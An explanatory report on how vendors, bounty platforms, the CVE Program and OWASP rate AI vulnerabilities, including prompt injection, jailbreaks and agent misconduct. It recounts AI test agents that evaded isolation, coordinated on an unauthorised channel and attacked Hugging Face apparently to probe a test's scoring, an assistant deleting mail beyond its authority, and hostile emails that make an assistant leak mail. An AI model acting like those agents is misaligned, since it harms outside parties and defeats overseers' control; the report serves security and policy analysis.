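Vendors often learn of flaws in their AI products from outside researchers, and must judge each report well before anyone publishes a CVSS score. Many run a bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for valid reports under published rules. Some also publish a bug bar, a table that gives each type of vulnerability a severity level according to its effect. Whoever handles the report finds the matching row and reads off the level, without using a vector or formula.

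### Which reports count

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the vulnerability policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of the companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The sample came from product lists by the market research company Gartner, so it probably misses small open-source projects.

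Where policies did mention AI, they agreed best on flaws that would be serious in any software:

| Type of report | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
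| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Eight vendors excluded reports that showed too little harm, seven excluded reports of the model behaving as expected, and five excluded reports of behaviour that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently.

A vendor can therefore settle the most important question, whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability, without rating anything. FIRST's rules on attack complexity or user interaction matter only once someone has accepted that it does. If the email assistant's vendor decides that following instructions in a message is expected behaviour, the flaw gets no score or reward.

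Only 33 of the bounty programmes published what they pay for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same severity tiers and rewards as for other software, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Very few vendors had written severity criteria specifically for AI. Piao and colleagues found that four companies, including Microsoft, had such criteria among the nine that did most to encourage AI reports.

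### Microsoft's bug bar for AI

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) described AI threats for Microsoft's security staff in a supplement to the company's existing bug bar. The supplement covered poisoned training data, stolen models and other attacks, but set no severity levels. The company published those in August 2023, in the Microsoft Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems.

By June 2026, Microsoft was rating prompt injection by what the attacker achieves against another user and whether that user has to do anything:

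| What the attacker can do | What the victim must do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing | Critical |
| The same | Something, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Only influence the model's output | Makes no difference | None ("content-related issue") |

The same rows, and so the same severity levels, apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker slightly alters a valid input, such as an image, to make the model produce a wrong output.

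Microsoft judges content-related issues separately, under its responsible AI principles. They can be in or out of scope, but they get no severity rating. Manipulated text can do harm, but how much depends on what it says and who believes it, and a table of technical effects doesn't include those factors.

### Rating a leak by the kind of data

Another part of the table covers attackers who infer confidential information by using the model through its normal interface. If they took the same information from badly configured storage, Microsoft's ordinary rules would apply.

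The severity level depends on how sensitive the information is, which Microsoft grades using four classes from its bug bar for online services. Disclosing Highly Confidential data, such as payment data or customer data, would do significant harm to a business or to its shareholders, partners or customers. Disclosing Confidential data, such as confidential source code, would do them moderate harm. General data is business data not meant for the public, and Public data is meant for everyone.

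| What the attacker works out | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Sensitive details of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Sensitive properties of the training data overall | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
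| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

The two highest classes always lead to the same level here, so there is no need to choose between them. In the online services table, they usually lead to different levels.

Copying a confidential model is the only entry rated Critical. The vendor is the main victim of that attack, whereas the others may mainly harm customers or people described in the training data. A stolen model could be worth a great deal, so the rating has some justification, but it also shows that a vendor is likely to weigh its own losses most carefully when rating severity.

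The rating also depends too much on how the data leaks. If a hostile email makes an assistant send out its owner's messages without the owner clicking anything, the leak is rated Critical, whatever the messages contain. If an attacker gets the model to reveal what another user typed into it, the leak is rated Important at most, even if the text is the same.

Microsoft rates these leaks only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result, but it doesn't specify how confident. It is therefore unclear whether a guess about someone's medical history that is right 60% of the time would qualify.

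The table gives no severity for extracting a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), whatever the prompt contains. Microsoft doesn't treat this as a vulnerability, so developers are responsible for keeping passwords and other secrets out of the prompt.

### What changed after 2023

Microsoft's severity table used to list system prompt extraction as a vulnerability. In August 2023, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* rated it by the classification of the prompt, as it did other leaks.

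Microsoft's table previously called prompt injection "command injection", but now uses the more common name. Microsoft chose the earlier name to make clear that getting text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does, and to include commands hidden in images.

A more consequential change is that manipulated output now counts towards severity only if the attacker takes data or performs a privileged action. In 2023, a flaw was more severe if other users saw the manipulated response or if it affected decisions about them. Suppose a stranger's email can't make the assistant leak anything, but can make it tell the finance director that a false invoice has been approved. That would have counted towards a higher severity in 2023, but under the later table it looks like a content-related issue with no severity, even if the director pays the invoice.

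Microsoft's classification has also covered vulnerabilities that let an attacker tamper with a model's training. In 2023, Microsoft considered these out of scope if they affected only the attacker. In a later version of the classification, it rated them Low in that case, and Critical if the model's output reached other users or affected decisions about those users.

Microsoft reserves the right to change its classifications at any time, and readers can't tell from the word "Critical" in an old advisory which edition of the table was used. A CVSS vector, by contrast, begins with the version it follows.

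### The email assistant in Microsoft's table

Here are four versions of the email assistant's flaw under both systems. The levels come from applying the table, and the scores from the version 3.1 formula:

| Version of the flaw | Microsoft's level | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads new mail by itself and leaks the mailbox | Critical | 7.5 (High) |
| The owner must first ask for a summary | Important | 6.5 (Medium) |
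| The assistant reads mail by itself, but can reach only a folder of routine messages | Critical | 5.3 (Medium) |
| The message distorts a summary but leaks nothing | None | 5.3 (Medium), if Integrity is Low |

Microsoft's table rates the leaks more severely and the distorted summary less severely. It avoids the disputes over Scope and Attack Complexity that changed the CVSS score by a point or more, though the two assessors would still have to agree on whether the owner takes part.

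The trainee's assistant and the chief lawyer's get the same level because the level depends on whether the attack harms another user, not on who that user is. Data classification can't separate the two either. The prompt injection rows don't use it, and even if they did, Microsoft lists "customer data" as an example of Highly Confidential data, which would cover both the trainee's lunch arrangements and the merger terms.

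This is less of a fault from the vendor's point of view, because Microsoft fixes a hosted assistant once for all its customers and can reasonably rate the flaw for the worst case among them. But that rating doesn't help a customer decide whose assistant to switch off first.

Microsoft considers the victim's position elsewhere. In its online services table, one example of a Critical flaw lets an attacker sign in as "another highly privileged user" without that user doing anything. Microsoft also rates cross-site request forgery there, an attack that makes a signed-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. The flaw is Critical if the request performs a highly privileged administrative action, and Moderate if it only adds a note to someone's account. A similar distinction would suit agents, but it would still not account for the lawyer, whose account may have ordinary privileges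 but contain very sensitive mail.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google first handled many AI reports through a programme for abuse risks. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines abuse risks as product features that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. The feature often has to stay, so the remedy is usually to limit its misuse. The AI criteria that Google (2023) published for its programme excluded harmful answers that were already available online.

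In October 2025, Google moved AI reports into a separate programme. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the highest base reward is $20,000, and multipliers can raise it to $30,000. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes the new rules as clearer for researchers.

Google's reward depends on the kind of attack and the product. SecurityWeek reports that Google has three product tiers, with the AI features of Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace office applications in the top one. An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in the top tier and $15,000 in the middle one. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either. So a flaw that made an email assistant in Workspace's core applications leak mail would earn up to $15,000, and one that also made it delete mail would earn up to $20,000. Microsoft's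 table does not distinguish between taking data and acting on the victim's behalf.

Bounty amounts are an imperfect guide to severity, because a company may pay more for flaws in a product to draw researchers to it.

OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bug bounty on March 25, 2026, alongside its existing security bounty. The programme accepts reports in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds of harm. Its staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes.

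The 50% rule explicitly addresses a problem that CVSS leaves to the assessor, but it's a threshold for accepting a report and doesn't measure the flaw's severity. The attack on the email assistant, which works one time in five, would fail the test even though an attacker can send more messages. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether a series of messages counts as one attempt or several.

The rule may exclude few attacks on coding agents for now. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites an analysis of 78 studies in which attacks tailored to the target's defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. For a better-defended product, the rule could exclude many attacks, including some that would gain an attacker a lot when run against thousands of mailboxes.

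Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, though Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request. The main policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name, so a researcher who found the mailbox leak would have to argue that it was a flaw in the product and not just a bad response from the model.

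Anthropic also separates core from non-core assets, and treats products in beta or research preview as non-core for their first month. A report about a new agent could therefore move up a category after that month, even if the harm to users is unchanged.

One of Anthropic's rules covers a mode in which Claude Code, its coding agent, edits files without asking. Other software on the machine may then run an edited file. Anthropic doesn't count this as a vulnerability and holds the user responsible for turning the mode on. The Cursor flaw also depended on an automatic mode, but in that case the agent ran commands its user had never approved.

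GitHub, which Microsoft owns, places more responsibility on the user. Its *Raising the bar* lists prompt injection through "content the user chose to feed to an AI tool" as a shared responsibility, and such reports generally don't count as a bypass of GitHub's security. Under Microsoft's own table, the same kind of attack could be rated Important if it took another user's data. GitHub's reasoning fits the email assistant case poorly, because an owner who asks for a summary has chosen to share the inbox but hasn't chosen the stranger's message, though a vendor could still use that reasoning to try to reject the report.

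### 0DIN, Bugcrowd and HackerOne

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, rates reports mainly by the type of flaw. Disclosure of a model's weights is Severe, and content manipulation, which includes poisoned training data, is High. Prompt injection ranges from Low to High, so the rating depends largely on the person reviewing the report. 0DIN rates an "interpreter jailbreak" Medium, even though this type includes attacks that escape the sandbox in which a model runs code. By comparison, the CVEs for code execution through coding agents had CVSS base scores from 7.8 to 10.0.

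The bounty platform Bugcrowd also starts from the type of flaw, using a taxonomy (Bugcrowd, 2016) that gives common flaws a baseline priority from P1, the most urgent, to P5. The baseline reflects general industry views of impact, how often Bugcrowd's customers accept such reports, and what they commonly exclude. A low priority may therefore mean that customers rarely want reports of that flaw. Bugcrowd says that the customer's environment and use cases ultimately determine the impact, and the owner of each programme makes the final decision. According to Bugcrowd's *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing*, the platform has used the taxonomy alongside a CVSS conversion tool since 2016.

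HackerOne's suggested criteria for AI depend more on who the victim is. *AI Bug Bounty* rates disclosing sensitive information about another user as Medium, with a suggested reward of $1,500, and disclosing information about only the current user as Low, with $500. But it rates "broad" disclosure of sensitive information as High, at $5,000, and "high-impact prompt injection" as Critical, at $7,000, so the leaking email assistant could fit any of the top three levels.

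A second document, HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, supports a Critical rating. It tells programmes to start from a system such as CVSS and adjust the result if it doesn't match the business impact. A flaw should be rated Critical regardless of its CVSS score if an attacker without privileges can directly obtain sensitive personal data about several users, and could do the same to a large share of all users over the internet. Sensitive data includes addresses and dates of birth, and mailboxes contain plenty of both. The rule depends on how many people one attacker can reach, which no CVSS base metric measures.

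The programmes disagree most clearly about system prompt extraction. Microsoft gives it no severity, and 0DIN rates it Low. HackerOne lists revealing "hidden system prompts" under High, but leaking a model's original prompt under Low if the information isn't sensitive.

For an assistant that leaks its owner's mailbox without any action by the owner, the different rules lead to these results:

| Programme | What mainly determines the rating | Result for the email assistant |
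|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Harm to another user and clicks needed; for inferred data, its classification | Critical |
| Google | Kind of attack and product tier | Up to $15,000 in the top two tiers |
| OpenAI | Harm to a victim through their agent, and a 50% success rate | Accepted only if it works often enough |
| Anthropic | Whether the flaw is in the product, and whether the asset is core | Depends on how Anthropic reads the report |
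| 0DIN | Type of flaw | Low to High |
| Bugcrowd | Type of flaw, then the programme owner's judgement | A baseline that the owner can change |
| HackerOne | Effect, and whether it reaches another user | Medium to Critical |

### Are levels better than scores?

Microsoft's table is quick to use. For the email assistant, the person handling the report needs to know whether another user's data can leak and whether that user has to do anything for that to happen. A vendor can test both. Two people would probably choose the same row more often than they would produce the same CVSS vector, though that is a guess based on the table's wording.

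Rating by effect also suits agents that misuse legitimate access. With EchoLeak, the CVSS scorers had to decide whether Copilot had crossed a security boundary. Raters using the bug bar don't have to decide this, because the owner's data has leaked either way.

The drawback is that very different flaws get the same rating. A flaw that makes an assistant leak a few routine messages and one that makes it hand over a company's whole archive are both Critical if neither needs a click. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but the table has no rule for an attack that usually fails.

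A more serious objection is that most of these programmes let the company decide what is in scope and change the rules when it likes. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all paid researchers for flaws in agents and then kept quiet about them. A careful internal rating doesn't help customers who never hear of the flaw. CVSS doesn't make vendors disclose flaws either, but outsiders can see from a published vector which judgement they disagree with.

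Customers also can't adapt a severity level published on its own to their own deployment. A company whose lawyers must approve every outgoing message can change one metric and recalculate a CVSS score. With Microsoft's level, it would have to guess which row Microsoft had used and whether the approval counted as a click.

### Putting both in one advisory

Microsoft publishes its own severity level alongside a CVSS score. Its entry for the Semantic Kernel flaw lists a CVSS base score of 9.9 (Critical) and the level "Important", so how severe the flaw looks depends on which rating a reader sees. Neither rating is necessarily a mistake, because Microsoft's level comes from its own guidelines and has no fixed conversion to a CVSS score.

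An advisory can make this much less confusing by naming the scale beside each rating and explaining the level. For the email assistant, the vendor could write that it rates the flaw Critical on its own scale because a stranger can take another user's data without that user clicking anything, and that the CVSS-B score is 7.5. The advisory should also include the CVSS vector and state what the assistant can read. The company could then recalculate the CVSS score for the trainee and the lawyer, while the vendor's level stayed the same.

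The vendor shouldn't raise the score from 7.5 to 9.0 just to make the severity labels match. HackerOne's adjustments are reasonable for deciding a reward, but if a programme publishes only the adjusted rating, readers can't separate the flaw's technical properties from the programme's view of its business impact.

A vendor could also give its own rating through the Provider Urgency metric in CVSS 4.0, but the metric's four values don't measure quite the same thing as the four levels of Microsoft's bug bar. For example, a flaw in a hosted assistant may be Critical until the vendor fixes it, but after that the customer may have nothing urgent left to do.

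## How is harmful AI behaviour rated when there is no software flaw to patch?

CVSS presupposes a flaw in a product and an attacker who exploits it. An AI system can do harm when either is missing. The email assistant could do so in at least three ways without leaking anything to a stranger:

- Its owner words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules and explains how to make a weapon. This is a jailbreak.
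- Its owner tells it to send a false invoice to everyone in the address book, and it does. The assistant works properly, and the owner misuses it.
- Its owner asks it to tidy the mailbox, and it deletes five years of correspondence that the owner wanted to keep. The agent exceeds its authority, although nobody has attacked anything.

### Which of these can receive a CVE?

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of "conditions or behaviors" that allows someone or something to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. CNAs may not accept or refuse a case solely because the product uses AI. They shouldn't treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability,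 but if they can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, they should assign an identifier. Applying these rules to the three cases takes some interpretation.

A jailbreak that only produces dangerous text probably doesn't qualify. The user gains no access to anyone's data, and nothing stops working. Even if one treats the model's refusal to discuss weapons as a security policy that the jailbreak violates, the CVE Program tells CNAs not to count the bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques. Exceptions include techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and those whose implementation has a specific flaw.

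Safeguards against jailbreaks fit that description well. Vendors train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests and answers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of such safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, so a CNA can't use it to judge whether a particular safeguard is imperfect or fundamentally ineffective.

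An earlier version of the exception, in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), gave the example of a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. Under that version, a vendor's claim to protect against a particular jailbreak could have made a bypass eligible. The current wording gives a CNA more reason to look at why the safeguard failed.

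Some vendors have set their own rules for which problems get a CVE. OpenAI (2025), which is a CNA for its own products, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and asks researchers to report them through other channels. It also generally doesn't assign CVEs to problems on its servers.

A vendor's refusal doesn't have to be final. If the problem is already public, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that the problem is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier. A researcher who published a jailbreak could therefore have the refusal reviewed, though the Root would probably agree with the vendor under the current rules.

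The case for assigning a CVE to the false invoices is even weaker, because the owner had permission to send email and the assistant sent it. If the owner instead used a coding agent to break into another company's server, the flaw in that server might qualify for a CVE, but no more than if the owner had typed the commands by hand.

The deleted correspondence is harder to classify because the second part of the CVE definition doesn't mention an attacker. Suppose the owner had marked a folder as protected and the assistant deleted it because the software never checked for the mark. The missing check allows a violation of policy, and a CNA could reasonably assign a CVE to it. If the owner had instead given the assistant permission to delete mail, and the model selected the wrong messages, there would be no missing check to assign a CVE to.

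CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, but generally not if an authorised user has changed a well-documented setting. The case for a CVE would be stronger if an assistant could delete mail by default and the owner didn't know it could than if the owner had turned that ability on.

### Is the flaw in the model or in the application?

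In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025), which governs the CVE Program, discussed a draft playbook from its AI working group on when to assign CVEs to AI products. The group had found that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. Board members wanted precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a firmer position. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users fix it. It expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with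 the application that passed on the query. NVIDIA makes an exception only for a model deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour.

This works well for the missing check in the email assistant, which is a fault in the application. It is less convincing for jailbreaks. Unlike a database, a model may be trained to refuse harmful requests. A vendor may put a great deal of effort into that training, and customers may choose the model partly because of it. When a jailbreak gets past the training, it is hard to argue that the model performed as intended. NVIDIA's argument about usefulness is stronger. Customers can't install a patch for a technique that works on many models, and a catalogue full of such entries would make it harder to find the flaws they can fix.

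The catalogue of weakness types has a similar problem. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists four AI weaknesses, including failure to neutralise input used in prompts and failure to validate a model's output. The second could cover an agent that exceeds its authority, if the software carries out the model's choices without checking them. MITRE acknowledges that AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit.

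### What confidentiality, integrity and availability leave out

An assessor could try to score the three cases anyway. The weapon instructions damage neither the assistant's data nor its operation, so all three damage ratings are None and the CVSS score is 0.0. To get a higher score, the assessor would have to treat the model's dangerous knowledge as confidential data. Rating that loss High would give 7.5, the same score as the leaked mailbox. The score would be the same whether the model explained how to pick a lock or how to make a nerve agent.

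The false invoices also score 0.0, because the owner's mail stays private, unaltered and available. The invoices harm the recipients who pay them, but the subsequent system ratings in version 4.0 don't count this loss because the recipients' computers haven't been compromised either. The Safety value doesn't count it because it covers physical injury, not financial loss.

CVSS describes the damage from the deleted correspondence better. If the assistant altered or deleted nearly everything, Integrity and Availability would both be High. But the exploitability metrics, which cover things like where the attacker was and what privileges they needed, don't apply because there was no attacker. An assessor who entered the most severe values for them anyway would get a version 3.1 score of 9.1. Changing only Attack Vector would lower the score to 7.7 for Local or 6.1 for Physical, so a metric that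 doesn't apply can change the result by up to 3.0 points.

None of these scores would measure how often the assistant oversteps, whether it stops when told to, or whether it reports what it has done. Those facts matter more when the owner is deciding whether to keep using it. OWASP has tried to cover some of this by scoring agent risks such as goal manipulation and untraceability.

### Security findings and safety findings

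Bug bounty programmes still have to decide what to pay for reports of harmful behaviour. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) describes how the bounty platform Intigriti does this. Intigriti keeps CVSS for security findings, which concern the system's data, capabilities and actions. In Barlow's example, prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot look up another customer's order, which is an ordinary loss of confidentiality.

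For safety findings, such as harmful, misleading or biased output, Intigriti draws up a separate severity table with each customer. The level depends on the kind of harm, who is exposed to it, how exposed they are in practice, and what the customer considers its worst case. A model that produces hateful language while marketing a children's book would do far more damage to the company than one that does so on an internal page. The same behaviour could also be much more serious for a bank than for an entertainment app.

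Barlow wants programmes to reward the severity and repeatability of the outcome rather than the ingenuity of the jailbreak, which people tend to focus on. This is sensible, because a crude request that reliably makes the email assistant send abusive replies to clients is a bigger problem for its owner than an ingenious one that makes it swear in private.

Microsoft doesn't assign a severity to content issues of this kind, so a customer-specific table at least gives the people handling reports a way to rate them. But the division between security and safety is least clear for agents. Barlow lists "unsafe tool use" among the safety findings, while her description of security includes the actions a system can take. The assistant that deletes its owner's correspondence falls under both. A programme could score any damage to data or services with CVSS and use the outcome table for the rest, but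 it would still have to decide how to apply CVSS to damage that no attacker caused.

A table built around the customer's worst case can also underrate harm to third parties. Intigriti aims to identify financial and regulatory exposure, brand damage and harm to customers, but the recipients of false invoices may not be the company's customers, and the victims of a weapon almost certainly aren't. A company might rate such outcomes highly because of the publicity, but the rating would then reflect damage to its reputation rather than harm to the victims. Since each customer has its own table, outsiders also can't compare a High from one programme with a High from another. Intigriti sells this service, and its proposal is more useful to a company deciding what to pay than to a regulator deciding which risks to worry about.

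### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The proposal came out of a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon researchers reportedly got Anthropic's model Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Anthropic's tests indicated that several less capable models could do the same.

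Anthropic published the draft scale on June 30, when it brought Fable 5 back. It wants the scale to help developers and governments discuss the risk of a jailbreak in consistent terms. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on the scale with Anthropic.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. Resilient Cyber describes the range as running from minor intrusions into the "safety margin" up to universal jailbreaks, which unblock entire classes of harmful behaviour. The safety margin consists of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. An answer to such a request shows that the classifier has failed, but it may not help an attacker at all.

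Four measures contribute to the rating. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in CVSS:

| Measure | Low | High | Nearest CVSS metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts | None |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of targets | It works for many offensive tasks | None |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Attack Complexity, in part |
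| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known and available online | Exploit Maturity, roughly |

The ease measure includes the number of attempts a jailbreak needs, which FIRST explicitly excludes from Attack Complexity in CVSS 4.0. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier should lower the severity on this scale, even though the technique still occasionally works.

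Capability gain is the measure least like anything in CVSS, because it compares the jailbroken model with whatever else is available. A jailbreak could become less severe without being fixed if someone released another model that gives the same help freely. In CVSS, a flaw in one email assistant keeps its base score however many other assistants have similar flaws. The comparison makes sense for dangerous knowledge, since an attacker who can get it elsewhere gains little from the jailbreak. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could call its own jailbreaks minor because its competitors' models were just as easy to misuse.

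The measure also favours Anthropic's side of the dispute. If weaker models could reproduce what the Amazon researchers found, the capability gain was low, and the government appears to have overreacted. That may well be correct, but Anthropic both ran the tests and drafted the scale. Resilient Cyber argues that a framework owned by the companies it is used to judge will lack credibility. The newsletter's author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to maintain the framework, but he isn't neutral either, because he is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project.

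Gleave makes a related complaint in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, based on his experience leading FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He says developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale could help with the disputes over severity, provided the developer isn't the only one who applies it. Anthropic has said it will open a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which would give researchers somewhere to report them.

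The scale also doesn't account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a very different event in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's production systems. The CVSS base score has the same limitation, and Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't add the missing context themselves. The scale also doesn't cover agents that cause harm without a jailbreak.

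### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

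Any flaw the agents used to get into Hugging Face's systems could receive a CVSS score as usual, whether a person or an agent had found it. It should also have a CVE if other companies run the affected software, so that they can fix it. A CVE would be possible but less useful if the flaw existed only in Hugging Face's own hosted service.

Weaknesses in OpenAI's isolation of the agents could also be scored in principle, since a barrier that failed to keep agents apart, or let them reach an outside company, clearly affects other systems. Flaws in an internal test environment probably wouldn't qualify for a CVE, because the CVE Program advises against assigning one for a product that was never publicly available. If a publicly available component caused the failure, that component could still receive one. If the cause was a misconfiguration, OpenAI wouldn't assign a CVE under its own policy.

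But a complete list of these flaws would leave out the most unusual parts of the breach. The agents coordinated through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and hundreds of them attacked a real company to get information about a test. CVSS has no metric for any of this. It would give a flaw the same score whether one agent or 700 had used it. Even if Hugging Face fixed every flaw the agents used, the agents would be just as likely to look for new ones elsewhere.

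The share of agents that took part, roughly 58%, is a better measure of the conduct than a severity score could be. But the agents were exchanging messages, so they weren't 700 independent cases, and the same model might behave quite differently alone or on a task that didn't involve hacking. The breach is also a less clear example of an agent exceeding its authority than the assistant that deletes mail, because OpenAI had asked for offensive work within a test.

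The alternative scales don't fit much better. The jailbreak scale doesn't apply because no user was trying to get past the model's safeguards. An outcome table like Intigriti's could give an attack on an outside company its highest rating, but only if OpenAI had included harm to companies that weren't its customers.

### Should such events have a vulnerability score at all?

There is a good case for handling the agents' conduct through incident reporting instead of vulnerability scoring. An incident report describes what happened, to whom, why, and what the people responsible have changed since, whereas a vulnerability score describes only what could happen. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach needed the sequence of events and the agents' messages, and would have learned very little from a score between 0 and 10. Customers also couldn't have installed a patch for the agents' behaviour.

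Scoring the event with CVSS could mislead readers. An assessor would have to invent an attacker, choose among exploitability ratings that don't apply, and publish a result that looks as precise as any other score. A reader who saw a 9.8 might assume that an update would solve the problem. NVIDIA's objection to filling the CVE catalogue with general properties of models also applies here.

Incident reporting also has gaps. It starts after something has gone wrong, so it can't rank a jailbreak that a researcher has found but nobody has used, which is a good reason to keep a separate scale for jailbreaks. Reports also depend on someone recognising what happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI only found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If only developers had to report their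 agents' misconduct, OpenAI would have had nothing to report for those four days.

The people who receive incident reports will also need a way to rank them. They could base severity on the harm that occurred, the number of people or organisations affected, and whether the developer managed to stop the agents. These are easier to establish afterwards than an attacker's hypothetical privileges. For a breach like the one at Hugging Face, it would probably be best to give each software flaw a CVSS score and link them all from one incident report, so that fixing the flaws doesn't close the inquiry into the agents.

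## Does adding agent characteristics to a CVSS score improve it?

OWASP is trying to adapt CVSS to agents with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which raises a flaw's CVSS score according to how autonomous, well connected and hard to monitor the affected agent is. Ken Huang, one of the project's leaders, credits more than 100 experts from industry, academia and government with the first public draft, v0.5, in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*. OWASP expected to finish version 1.0 in 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). Huang announced v0.8 on March 19, 2026 (*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and OWASP doesn't seem to have released a later version by early October.

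### The case for amplification

In *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks v0.8*, OWASP argues that the same flaw does more damage in an agent than in an ordinary program. An ordinary program's permissions limit the damage, but an agent can also plan, combine tools and remember. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. It considers the flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but Critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

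That example isn't the best one for the argument. An attacker who can read a database through a reporting tool already has the data. If an agent lets the attacker cause more damage, an assessor can record that in the CVSS damage ratings.

The argument for adding agent characteristics is stronger when CVSS has no metric for them. An agent with a long memory may follow a planted instruction for weeks. If it also keeps poor logs, its owner may never find out what it did. Two flaws can therefore share a CVSS vector but differ widely in how long an attack lasts and how hard it is to investigate.

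### The ten factors

An assessor rates ten characteristics as 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
| Language | Takes structured input only | Uses natural language to look things up | Natural language directly drives its actions |
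| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Decides from broad signals |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full record of its decisions | Partial logs | Little way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Can take on roles or cross between customers |
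| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or run new code |

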